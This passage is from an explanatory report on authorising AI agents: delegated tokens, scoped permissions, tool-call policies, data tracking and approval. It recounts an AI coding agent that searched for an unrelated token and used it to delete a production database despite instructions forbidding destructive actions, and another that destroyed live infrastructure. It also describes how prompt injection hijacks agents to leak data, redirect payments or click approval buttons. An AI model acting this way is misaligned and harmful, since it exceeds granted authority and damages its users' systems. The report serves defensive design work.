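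### Three hops with one sub-agent

Delegation from one person to one agent is the easy case. According to *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, an article from the access-control vendor Permit.io, delegation breaks down when one agent calls another, because the final service often receives only the second agent's credential, without the limits the user originally set.

Suppose the invoice agent hands the job of checking supplier details to a sub-agent. Priya signs in at 10:00 and starts the task from the accounts application.

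| | Hop 1: Priya to invoice agent | Hop 2: invoice agent to sub-agent | Hop 3: sub-agent to supplier database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Priya | Priya | Priya |
| Actor | None, since Priya acts directly | Invoice agent | Sub-agent, with the invoice agent recorded as earlier actor |
| Audience | Invoice agent | Sub-agent | Supplier database |
| Scope | Read suppliers, prepare payment for invoice 4417 | Read suppliers | Read the record of supplier 208 |
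| Expiry | 11:00 | 10:12 | 10:05 |

At the second and third hops, the agent exchanges the token it received for a new one. The sub-agent can't use the hop 2 token directly at the database, because that token was issued for a different audience. It also can't use the hop 3 token to prepare a payment, because that token has the wrong audience and scope. If something goes wrong, investigators can see from the database log that Priya and both agents were involved.

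The table depends on two things that token exchange does not guarantee. The scope narrows at each hop only if the authorisation server refuses requests for more, because the standard leaves this to the server's policy. Under RFC 8693, the earlier actor is recorded for information only and a service must not use it to decide on access, so a company that wants to block all requests that have passed through a particular agent has to do so when the server issues the token. NIST lists a draft standard called Transaction Tokens that would carry the original limits through the whole chain of calls.

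Even the hop 3 token is only a partial answer to the fourth question. It grants permission to read the record of supplier 208, whereas Priya asked for a genuine invoice to be paid correctly. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension, narrows this difference by letting a token hold structured details, such as a recipient and a maximum amount. Specifying more of these limits reduces what a hijacked agent can do with the token.

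### What a thief gains from a token

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. A thief who copies the hop 3 token from a log file at 10:03 can read one supplier's record for two minutes. The hop 1 token would be much more useful to a thief, who could present it to the invoice agent until 11:00 and pass for Priya within the scope of the task. A stolen API key would work until someone noticed the theft and replaced the key.

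Binding an access token to the sub-agent's key makes a stolen copy mostly useless. When the authorisation server issues the token, it includes a hash of the sub-agent's public key. Under DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), the sub-agent then uses its private key to sign a short statement for every request, containing the address it is calling, the type of request, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. The database checks that the signing key matches the hash in the token, so it rejects requests from a thief who has the token but not the private key. Copying an old signed statement as well doesn't help much, because the statement is valid only briefly and for one address, and the database can reject a number it has already received. Mutual TLS can provide the same protection if the token contains a hash of the sub-agent's certificate.

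Binding doesn't stop an attacker who controls the sub-agent itself, because the attacker can make requests from inside the program that holds the private key, and every signature will be valid. An attacker can gain this control through prompt injection, without stealing anything.

In September, NIST (2026) published the final version of its guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. They cover tokens used by both humans and agents, since stolen long-lived tokens caused serious incidents well before agents became common.

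### Tokens that can only become narrower

Exchanging a token requires a call to the authorisation server at every hop. Macaroons, a type of token that Google researchers and colleagues introduced in 2014, let the holder narrow the token's permissions without contacting the server. They use an HMAC, a hash that can only be computed with a secret key.

The supplier database starts with a secret key *K* and creates a token with an identifier, *id*. Its signature is *s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *id*). To add a restriction *c*₁, such as "read only", the holder uses the existing signature as the key for the next one:

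*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, *c*₁)

The holder then discards *s*₀ and keeps *id*, *c*₁ and *s*₁. If the invoice agent holds this token, it can add a second restriction, *c*₂ = "supplier 208, before 10:05", by computing *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, *c*₂). It then gives the sub-agent *id*, *c*₁, *c*₂ and *s*₂.

The sub-agent can add more restrictions in the same way. It can't remove *c*₂, because that would require *s*₁, which it never received and can't work out from *s*₂. The database holds *K*, so it can recompute the whole chain and compare the last signature with the one it received. It can also check that the request satisfies every restriction.

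The narrowing relies on cryptography and doesn't depend on a server's policy. But a macaroon is a bearer token unless one of its restrictions ties it to a key, and it doesn't record who added each restriction. Any service that checks macaroons must also hold the secret that creates them, so a break-in at the database would let the attacker issue new ones. Biscuit, a newer design, avoids this by using public-key signatures. The invoice agent also keeps its own wider token, so narrowing protects the company from the sub-agent but doesn't reduce the invoice agent's own powers.

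### Testing delegation under a hijacked model

*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) states that developers have to combine these mechanisms themselves. Dantuluri and Sundi assume that an attacker controls everything the model produces, and ask whether the agent can still exceed the authority it received. Both work for VotalAI, which sells LLM Shield, a product that applies the same principles. The paper devotes a section to the product.

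They set eight requirements. Authority must trace back to a person, narrow at each hop, and take the form of short-lived credentials bound to one program. Keys must change automatically, revocation must be prompt, logs must reveal tampering, and something other than the model must decide what is allowed. By their reading, none of nine existing standards and token designs meets all eight. Token exchange, for example, records the chain of delegation but only partly ensures that authority narrows, while SPIFFE handles key binding and replacement but not narrowing.

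They then examined three agent frameworks and MCP's authorisation rules against four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that gains extra permissions, and a compromised sub-agent.

| System | Method | Result with default settings |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.10 | Ran a scripted agent | Vulnerable to all four, meets no requirement |
| CrewAI 1.15.13 | Inspected code | Vulnerable to all four, meets no requirement |
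| AutoGen 0.7.5 | Inspected code | Vulnerable to all four, meets no requirement |
| MCP authorisation, July 2026 | Read the specification | Partial protection against stolen tokens, vulnerable to the rest |

The three frameworks are not presented as providing authorisation, so the result describes a missing layer that developers have to add. The ratings also involve judgement. Two of the paper's tables rate the MCP specification differently on key replacement, revocation and audit logs.

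Dantuluri and Sundi wrote a broker, about 160 lines of Python, that sits between agents and tools. At each hop it issues a new short-lived token, narrower than the last and bound to the receiving agent's workload identity. It checks every tool call against the token and records the chain of delegation. Revoking a token also disables every token derived from it.

The broker blocked all four attacks, which had all succeeded against a deliberately permissive comparison system. It also resisted 11 attacks on its own design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. Random forgeries would practically never match a sound signature, so the forgery test mainly rules out mistakes in the code. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised sub-agent could reach 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 under the permissive system. The gap is this large because the permissive system gave every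 sub-agent a token for everything. The more useful finding is that under the broker, a sub-agent's reach stays the same as the company adds more tools.

Each check took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop. Running the broker as a separate service would add network delays, but these would usually be short compared with the time a model takes to answer.

In one further test, as Dantuluri and Sundi expected, an attacker who could present the victim's workload identity was able to use a stolen token. The protection from key binding therefore depends entirely on the process that issues identities. Dantuluri and Sundi have not yet connected the broker to any of the frameworks or tested it with a live model. They have not released the code, so outsiders can't repeat the measurements.

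The claim that the broker blocks confused deputies is also too broad. The broker stops a hijacked agent from acting outside its delegated task, but it can't prevent misuse within the task unless the token fixes details such as the account number.

### Watching what an authorised agent does

In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) approach the fourth question by comparing an agent's behaviour with its task. They study agents on high-performance computing clusters, which are large machines that many research groups share. An agent there usually runs with its user's full credentials, which may cover several unrelated projects. If a poisoned data file hijacks the agent, the agent can send confidential data out through its encrypted connection to the model and still pass every identity check.

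Attestation normally means a signed report of which software a machine is running. Li and colleagues use the word for a signed record of what an agent has done. Their system, AEGIS, works in four steps:

1. A profile for each job lists the files, network addresses, tools and data volumes the task needs. AEGIS ties the profile to the job's number in the cluster's scheduler.
2. A probe in the operating system of each machine records when the agent opens, reads or writes files, connects to the network, sends data or starts programs.
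3. Every second, the probe's results go in a signed bundle to a central verifier, which compares them with the profile. The verifier also looks for one agent writing to a location from which another soon reads, a possible sign that they are passing data between them.
4. Depending on how serious a violation is, the system slows the agent, removes its file access, suspends the job, or ends it and revokes the credentials.

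Three of the four test attacks hid instructions in shared research data, a temporary folder used by several jobs, and a compromised tool. In the fourth, two agents cooperated to move data out. AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials, after a median of about half a second. This delay was mostly waiting time, because the attacks began halfway through the one-second interval. By then the agents had sent between 50 and 519 bytes, which is a tiny part of a genomics dataset but enough for a password or an API key.

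The verifier used less than 0.055% of the processor's time, but the probe slowed continuous file reading by 28.3% in a worst-case test. On recorded versions of the four attacks, three simpler defences each caught two, and another caught none.

The detection results provide little evidence of how well AEGIS would detect other kinds of attack. Removing any one of four specialised checks made it miss exactly one attack, so the test suite contains roughly one attack for each check. AEGIS also raised no false alarms in 42 legitimate actions. If those actions were independent and typical, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%, which would be far too high for agents that perform thousands of actions a day.

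Li and colleagues acknowledge that the protection is only as good as the profile. A language model can draft the profile from a description of the task, but they recommend human review where security matters most. The method would also help the invoice company less than a research cluster. It would detect the agent opening payroll files or contacting an unknown address, but not a fraudulent payment request, which involves the same system calls as a correct one.

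### A thousand copies of one agent

At the end of the month, the company might run 1,000 copies of the invoice agent for a few minutes each. Should the copies share one identity, or should each have its own?

If a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent under the shared name "invoice-agent", an administrator can write one policy for all of them. SPIFFE can give every copy this name while issuing each its own certificate and key. If one copy reads a malicious invoice, the company can then identify that copy by its key and stop it while the other 999 keep running. If all the copies shared one key, the company would have to stop them all. The logs must record which certificate belonged to which copy, because the copy will have disappeared by the time anyone investigates.

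SpruceID, which sells digital identity software, recommends a similar division in its comments to NIST. It says an agent should have a lasting identity that belongs to an organisation, and temporary permissions that are specific to a task.

The payment service should apply the $100,000 daily cap to the combined total for all copies that share a name, even though revocation applies to individual keys. If it applied the cap to each copy separately, 1,000 copies could prepare $100 million in payments a day.

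### A new model under the old name

When Anthropic replaced the model behind its incident-response agent, the agent began asking another agent for code fixes. A workload identity would normally stay the same when the model is replaced, because its registration describes the program that calls the model, and that program may not have changed.

It seems better for the company to keep the agent's name when its model changes and add the model version as a separate field in the credential. If every new model required a new identity, each update would break existing permissions and split the agent's history in the logs. Using that field, the payment service could accept "invoice-agent" only with versions that someone has reviewed, while less sensitive services ignore the field.

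This works best if the company runs the model itself and can hash the weights when it loads them. If an outside provider runs the model, the field contains only the name the provider reports, and proving which model is running takes other methods. Practice isn't settled, and *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), asks respondents which details an agent's identity must include and whether they should be fixed or change with the task.

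### A sub-agent in another company

Suppose a credit agency's agent checks suppliers for the invoice company. The two companies have separate identity services, and neither has any reason to accept the other's certificates. If they exchange the services' public keys, the invoice company can verify that a certificate came from the credit agency, but it still relies on the agency to give each program the right name.

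A token naming Priya doesn't tell the credit agency who she is, and the company may not want to disclose her name. If the agency's agent passes the work to a third firm, the invoice company will know only if the agency records this and shares the record. Revoking a token helps only if the receiving service checks for revocation or the token expires soon. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture*, from a consultancy that builds such systems, likewise treats delegation between organisations and delegation within one as separate problems. It adds that an agent may act for several people within a single task, which a token with one subject can't express. If Priya and a colleague share a batch of invoices, the agent should use a separate token for each of them.

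The invoice company can avoid much of this by not delegating access. It can send the credit agency a supplier's name and receive a rating without issuing any token for its own systems. But if the outside agent has to act inside the company's systems, for example to correct a supplier's record, the company's own authorisation server should issue a short-lived token bound to that agent's key, so that the company at least controls what happens on its side.

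### How common these practices are

Reliable figures are scarce, and most come from companies that sell a solution. Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents* quotes a 2026 survey by Kiteworks, a data-security software vendor. In it, 63% of organisations could not enforce limits on what agents used data for, and 60% could not quickly stop a misbehaving agent. Zuplo, which sells API management software, warns readers that the percentages come from a vendor, but doesn't give the number of respondents. These figures measure control over agents more than identification, so they don't show how many companies still use shared keys.

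Zhou and colleagues, cited by Dantuluri and Sundi, studied 7,973 running MCP servers on the internet and found that over 40% offered tools without any authentication. They also tested 119 servers that used OAuth, and all of them had at least one flaw in how they implemented it. These servers were public, so the figures may not represent tools inside company networks, but they suggest that a server can adopt the right standard and still fail to check access properly.

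### NIST's agent identity project

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) builds example security systems from commercial products and publishes instructions for copying them. In February 2026 it proposed doing this for agent identity. In the concept paper, Booth and colleagues listed MCP, OAuth and SPIFFE among the candidate standards, and asked how an agent could prove its authority for a particular action and how to tie that action to a person's approval. They limited the first phase to agents inside organisations, excluding external agents from untrusted sources.

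The comment period closed on April 2. It drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference session by NIST's digital identity lead. He had earlier spoken of around 650 emails, most with dozens of pages of attachments, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. More respondents wanted to extend existing standards than to start again. The NCCoE also decided to cover consumers' agents, which are harder because a shop or bank has little control over a customer's agent and may be unable to tell it from the customer.

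Companies gave similar answers to a separate NIST request for information on securing agents. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that firms including Okta, Twilio and Cloudflare called for agents to have their own verifiable identities, and that respondents considered NIST's existing digital identity guidelines a necessary but incomplete basis. Several of these firms sell identity or access products, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement from the firms that have to buy them. The case for separate identities doesn't depend on their support, because an agent using a borrowed login leaves ambiguous logs, which are a problem for any investigator.

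The NCCoE has since published a summary of the comments on its concept paper, and in September it outlined a demonstration with agents that help develop and deploy software. On October 27, Booth and three co-authors (2026) set out ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. As Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. People should approve the riskier actions, and the agent should be unable to alter the record of its actions. The principles also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, a rule that Dantuluri and Sundi also treat as essential.

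NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's current page, invites comments on a rolling basis rather than by a new deadline. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI. The NCCoE plans to publish a practice guide with working examples from its laboratory. NIST acknowledges that existing standards and products do not yet fully meet all ten principles, so a company building an agent now has to fill some of the gaps itself.

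## How much authority an agent should have

Once the payment service has identified a request as coming from the invoice agent, acting for Priya, it still needs a rule about what the agent may do. That rule should take account of the agent's authority, meaning everything the agent can bring about, directly or through other programs and people. A permission covers one kind of action on one resource, such as reading the supplier database, and an agent's authority can be much wider than its permissions suggest. The invoice agent has no permission to release payments, but if a clerk releases everything in the queue each afternoon without checking it, the agent can in practice move money.

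### The confused deputy

A program can misuse its authority even when every permission check works as designed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so it had permission to write to any file there. Users could also choose a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user chose the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

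The compiler used its own authority on a file that the user had only named. In 1966, Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn had described capabilities, unforgeable tokens that both identify a resource and carry the right to use it. In a capability system, the user would open the debugging file with their own rights and pass the open file to the compiler. UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* show how this works in Unix. A user who can't write to the billing file would have no capability for it to pass on. The macaroons described under delegation work on a similar principle.

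Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege would have helped in a different way, by giving the compiler access only to the statistics file it needed to write instead of the whole directory. The compiler could not then have accessed the billing records. A user could still have destroyed the statistics by naming that file, because the compiler needed access to it for its job.

An agent that reads untrusted text is always in the same position as the Tymshare compiler. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) point out in *Authority Is Not a String* that the program running a coding agent holds the user's privileges, while the model chooses which files and commands to use them on. Only the person running the Tymshare compiler could supply a file name, but anyone whose text reaches an agent's model may influence its choice. This makes the agent a confused deputy, however carefully its developers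 write the rest of the code.

### Twelve tools for a task that needs two

Suppose the company connects the invoice agent to an accounting toolkit with 12 tools. Five read confidential records, four can send information outside the company, and the other three prepare payments, edit supplier records and produce reports. Priya forwards an email in which supplier 208 asks what postal address the company has for it. The agent needs two tools to answer, one that queries the supplier database and one that sends email.

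If the email contains a prompt injection and the agent has all 12 tools, the attacker can try to change bank details or prepare a payment. The attacker can also combine any of the five reading tools with any of the four sending tools, which gives 20 ways to leak data. If the agent has only the two tools it needs, it can't change bank details or prepare payments, and only one of the 20 combinations remains.

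The remaining combination still allows a serious leak. The agent could query the whole supplier table and email it to the attacker, using two calls that the company permits individually. Preventing this requires a stricter method.

| Method | What sets the limit | What the agent can do here |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed role | An administrator, once for the whole job | Use all 12 tools |
| Permissions for each task | A component outside the agent, before work starts | Query any supplier and email anyone |
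| Policy on every tool call | Rules about tools and their arguments | Query supplier 208 and email its registered address |
| Tracking of untrusted data | Rules about where each value came from | Send a supplier's data only to that supplier, following steps fixed before it reads the email |

### Permissions chosen for each task

Companies usually give employees fixed roles because nobody has time to reissue an employee's permissions for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can try to work out the necessary permissions each time. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, a September experiment, measured how well this works. In the design, an agent receives a permission only if it passes three checks:

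1. The role of the relevant department includes it.
2. A classifier that reads the task description predicts that the task needs it.
3. It doesn't form a forbidden combination with another permission, such as reading a database and contacting outside websites.

The dataset contains 600 tasks at a fictional company with six departments. Each task is labelled with the fewest permissions it needs, out of a possible 15. Noyan used 500 tasks for training and 100 for testing, and compared three classifiers. The first was RoBERTa-large, a small language model with 355 million parameters, which Noyan trained for the purpose in about 14 minutes. The second was Claude Haiku 4.5, which received only instructions and six examples. The third was a simple statistical model based on word frequencies.

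| | RoBERTa-large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Word frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks given a permission they didn't need | 23% | 42% | 33% |
| Tasks denied a permission they needed | 21% | 11% | 43% |

Noyan weighted each permission from 1 to 3 by risk, so an agent with all 15 permissions scores 31. Department roles alone removed 27.9% of this total. The roles and RoBERTa together removed 84.4%, nearly all of it due to RoBERTa. Adding the forbidden combinations did not lower the score further.

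Noyan ran no attacks and no agents, so the 84.4% doesn't measure a reduction in successful attacks. Removing necessary permissions also raises the figure, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. The remaining risk is more informative. At the setting Noyan recommends, RoBERTa left about 4.9 of the 31 risk points per task, and only about 0.5 of these came from permissions the task didn't need, so better scoping could remove little more.

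With roles and RoBERTa combined, 23% of tasks lacked at least one necessary permission and would fail or need someone to intervene. Noyan had decided beforehand that a deployable system should keep that share below 10%, with a precision of at least 0.90, and no setting achieved both.

The classifier sets the scope before the agent starts, so a hijacked agent can't widen it later. But Noyan acknowledges that the classifier will grant too much authority if an attacker can influence the task description. So when Priya forwards the supplier's email, the company should give the classifier her own instruction without the forwarded text.

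### Scoping under attack

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) tested whether limiting an agent's permissions to its task prevents harm from prompt injection. It used 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments, and five small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. After a model read the malicious text and produced a request, Hagverdiyev replayed the same request under different permissions. With a broad access token, between 8.9% and 37.8% of the requests led to harmful actions, depending on the model. With tokens limited to the task, none did.

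The models were just as compromised in both cases, and only the service's response changed. Any working scope check would have produced zero harm, because Hagverdiyev wrote the correct scope for each task by hand and defined harm as an out-of-scope request that the service carries out. The experiment shows that the check was sound, but not how much harm is possible within the scope.

Bouras and colleagues ran a harder test in which software had to choose the scope. In their system, CapScope, a separate model call receives the developer's request and a list of file names, but not the files' contents. It proposes permissions for the task, and ordinary code validates and freezes them before the coding agent opens a file. Each sub-agent receives only the permissions it needs. They used one model, qwen3.5-flash, to repair five small Python programs, and placed malicious instructions in five kinds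 of text the agents would read.

| Permissions | Injected action carried out | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 47 of 75 runs | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| One fixed policy | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy for each task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| Separate permissions for each sub-agent | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The fixed policy blocked familiar dangerous actions such as deleting whole directories, but the injected actions looked like ordinary project work. The task policy had to allow source code edits for the repair, so the sub-agent that ran the tests and read their output could edit code too. CapScope did not let that sub-agent edit code. The invoice company could similarly have one sub-agent read emails with no other tools, although the work would be slower. The sample is small, and longer tasks may need permissions that are harder to predict.

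### Checking every tool call

A tool-call policy can restrict who an agent emails, unlike a general permission to send email, because the policy also checks the arguments, which are the details the agent supplies with each call.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model writes a policy from the user's request, and software blocks any tool call the policy doesn't allow. After each tool result, the model may propose a revised policy. A solver, a program that determines whether logical formulas can be satisfied, checks whether the revision would allow any new calls. Progent applies the revision automatically if it only narrows the policy, but an expansion needs approval. For Priya's task, the policy might start by allowing a query for supplier 208 and an email to any address. Once the agent has found the registered address, the policy can narrow to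 that recipient.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, Progent reduced the attack success rate against an agent using GPT-4o from 39.9% to 1.0%. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The reduction is smaller for newer models. With Claude Sonnet 4, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it.

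*NOMOS* (2026) compiles an organisation's written policies into checks on tool calls. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, attacks succeeded against the two undefended models 46.5% and 44.1% of the time. With the checks in place, none of the malicious calls that the benchmark counts went through, but injected text still diverted payments to known payees. A rule that the invoice agent may pay only registered suppliers would have the same weakness, since an attacker could make the agent pay the wrong supplier.

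An attacker who knows the rules will look for this kind of weakness, so tests with a fixed set of attacks can make a policy look stronger than it is. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) identifies only one published test in which attackers adapted to a tool-call policy. It used a single attack template against Progent, and the defence held. Shi and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack and report that Progent still substantially reduced its success. These results are encouraging, but they are too little evidence to predict how well the policies would withstand a determined attacker.

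A policy also has no effect on actions that bypass it. Toyoda and colleagues list 15 routes by which an agent's decisions can take effect, including background programs, scheduled jobs and direct network connections. According to their analysis, five of these bypass every control outside the operating system's kernel, although they tested only four of the 15 on running systems. The invoice agent has few such routes if it can only call remote tools, while an agent with a command shell has many more.

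Shell access also makes rules about tools less useful. In *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), agents do everything through a single tool that runs one shell command at a time, so reading a file and sending it to a stranger both use the same tool. Attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average across 19 models, with rates ranging from 3.2% to 41.9%.

### Tracking untrusted data

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, goes further by preventing untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain its design. If Priya asks the agent to send supplier 208 the address on file, it works as follows:

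1. A privileged model receives Priya's request and descriptions of the tools, but no emails or records. It writes a short program that looks up supplier 208, extracts the postal address and emails it to the registered contact.
2. An interpreter runs the program. The privileged model never reads the results.
3. If the address is buried in a note, the program asks a second, quarantined model to extract it. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
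4. The interpreter records which sources contributed to each value. Before every tool call, it checks a policy, for example that data about a supplier may go only to that supplier or to staff.

An attacker who plants text in the note may make the quarantined model return a false address. But the text can't make the agent email a stranger, because the program contains no such step. The policy in step 4 covers the remaining danger, that the agent carries out a permitted step with harmful data.

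CaMeL keeps the privileged model away from untrusted text because tracking influence inside a model is difficult. Conventional tracking follows a value as a program copies it. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, 2026) argues that this fails in language models, where a sentence can change a decision without any of its words appearing in the output. Its system, NeuroTaint, tries to reconstruct such influence from records of what the agent did. NeuroTaint works offline, so it can help investigators but doesn't block an action as it happens.

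FIDES, another system from 2025, labels data by how confidential and trustworthy they are. Its planning model chooses one step at a time, but FIDES hides the contents of tool results from the model, as Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*.

The data policies matter as much as the separation between models. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports new runs of CaMeL with and without them. Without policies, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded when the agent used the model MiMo-v2.5. With policies, CaMeL blocked every attack, but its ability to complete legitimate tasks fell sharply. The paper also reports that a different design, RANDORI, achieved near-perfect security without this loss, so data tracking may not inherently cause it.

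Several of these systems were still vulnerable to an attack in which a user asks the agent to make the payment described in a document that an attacker controls. The invoice agent handles similar requests every day. Data tracking can show that an account number came from an invoice, but the company still has to decide whether that is an acceptable source. Checking the number against the supplier database is enough for existing suppliers, but someone has to confirm a new supplier's details independently.

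Protection can also fail when agents pass work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read job applications from a database, a second summarised them, and a third was supposed to send the summary to a colleague. All three used CaMeL. The second agent's request to the third contained the summary, which included an instruction planted in the database. The third agent treated the whole request as trusted, so it also emailed the applicants' data to an outsider. In a wider benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used it separately. None succeeded after the researchers added a separate channel for untrusted values. The agents had no data policies in these tests, so a rule about recipients might also have stopped the email.

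### Permissions that are dangerous together

Least privilege doesn't fully solve the problem, because an agent's permissions can combine to allow harm, as the reply to supplier 208 showed. A sandbox doesn't help if the harmful action uses a permitted route. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that permits email, which an injected prompt can use to send out sensitive data.

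Forbidding dangerous pairs of permissions can also block legitimate work. When Noyan removed the classifier and applied the forbidden pairs directly to department roles, three departments lost 11.5% to 13.6% of their authority, and 6% to 31% of their legitimate tasks were blocked. In the worst-affected department, none of the 28 blocked tasks needed both permissions in the forbidden pair. Noyan suggests blocking one permission only after an agent has used the other, but has not tested this.

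That would avoid many unnecessary refusals, but it wouldn't work for Priya's request, which requires both the database and email. To allow the reply but block the leak, the system needs a rule about which record the agent may read or who may receive it.

### When the agent discovers what it needs

Least privilege also assumes that someone can say in advance what a task requires. Shi and colleagues consider a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The agent can't know which tools it needs until it reads the list, and an attacker's instructions could arrive by email too.

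Fixing an agent's permissions in advance may block legitimate work. CapScope failed to complete two of its 75 repairs because the initial prediction omitted permission to edit the source code. But a system gives up much of its protection if it lets the text an agent reads determine the agent's actions. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes a task in which the user told a CaMeL agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program that could call whichever tool the file named. With data policies off, an attacker who controlled the file could control the agent.

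For work of this kind, an agent can start with read-only access and request more permissions as it proceeds. The protection then depends on who approves or denies those requests.

### Agents that work through a screen

When an agent operates a computer through its screen, limits are hard to apply to individual clicks, such as those that make a payment on a bank's website, because the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen. Separating planning from untrusted data is also awkward, since these agents normally look at the screen before every action.

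Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL by having the privileged model write a plan with branches for many possible screens. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for tasks with ordinary tools. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

The researchers assumed an attacker who knew the agent's task and tools and could roughly predict its plan. The attacker couldn't add steps to the plan but could use false information to steer the agent into one of its existing branches. For example, an advertisement could pose as a cookie notice and take the agent to a malicious site. Because policies on clicks are so hard to write, the invoice company would do better to use a payment service that takes structured requests than to let its agent operate the bank's website.

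Screen access can also undermine approval. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) reports that injected page text can make browser agents authorise access that was not mentioned in the task. An approval button therefore has to be somewhere the agent can't click it.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic found that users of its coding agent became less attentive. This is an example of approval fatigue, in which people who receive many approval requests stop reading them.

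Shi and colleagues found that when Progent approved every expansion of its policy automatically, as a careless user might, 1.0% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded. When a person reviewed the policies and removed inappropriate rules, none did. Careless approval did little damage in this test because the model that wrote the policies seldom proposed a harmful expansion. It could do more damage if an attacker targeted that model.

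In Progent, 6% of policy updates expanded the agent's permissions. At that rate, an invoice agent with 1,000 updates a day would send Priya 60 requests for approval, or one every eight minutes of her working day. The company could reduce this number by deciding routine cases in advance. Each remaining request should describe the effect, such as "replace supplier 208's bank account", because Priya can't judge a technical command without knowing its consequences.

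### Deleted data without an attacker

Two incidents in 2026 show how excess authority can cause damage even without an attacker. On February 26, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to set up a website, as he describes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (alexeyondata). He used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and records what exists in a state file. That file was still on his old computer, so Terraform began creating duplicates of everything.

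Grigorev stopped it, asked the agent to delete the duplicates and gave the agent an archive from the old computer. The agent unpacked the archive, replaced the current state file with the old one and ran Terraform's destroy command. This deleted a live course platform with two and a half years of students' work, along with its automatic snapshots. Amazon found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it after 24 hours. Fortune (2026) also traced the deletion to the setup mistake on the new laptop.

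Grigorev saw the agent's message about the destroy command and let it continue because the explanation seemed logical. He was paying attention, but he couldn't tell from the message that the live platform was included. The agent could reach that platform only because he had put both projects in one setup, against Claude's advice, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Deleting infrastructure was part of the task, so removing that permission would not have been practical, but separate accounts would have prevented the agent from reaching the platform.

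The other incident, on April 24, involved PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a credential problem during routine work in a test environment. It searched for another credential, found a token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could delete data. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive actions unless the user asked for them, but nothing outside the model enforced this.

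Crane and Railway disagree about whether he could have avoided the excess access. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be restricted by operation, environment or resource. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including ones for a single project or environment, but admits that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice clear. A token restricted to the test environment should have prevented the deletion. However, the project and environment limits he describes control where a token works, not which operations it allows, so they wouldn't have let Crane create a token that could only manage domains.

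Railway recovered the data and changed its service so that deletions requested by programs take effect only after 48 hours, as deletions made in its dashboard already did. An agent with too much authority can still request a deletion, but its owner has two days to cancel it. The invoice company could apply the same delay to changes of bank details and notify the supplier at its old address, so the supplier would have time to report a change it hadn't requested.

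## Isolation, credentials and exposed endpoints

Railway's 48-hour delay limits the harm from a bad request but does not prevent the request. The zero trust principle of assuming breach extends this approach to every component. A company can apply the principle by measuring and reducing how far a compromise reaches and how long it lasts.

### Reach and duration

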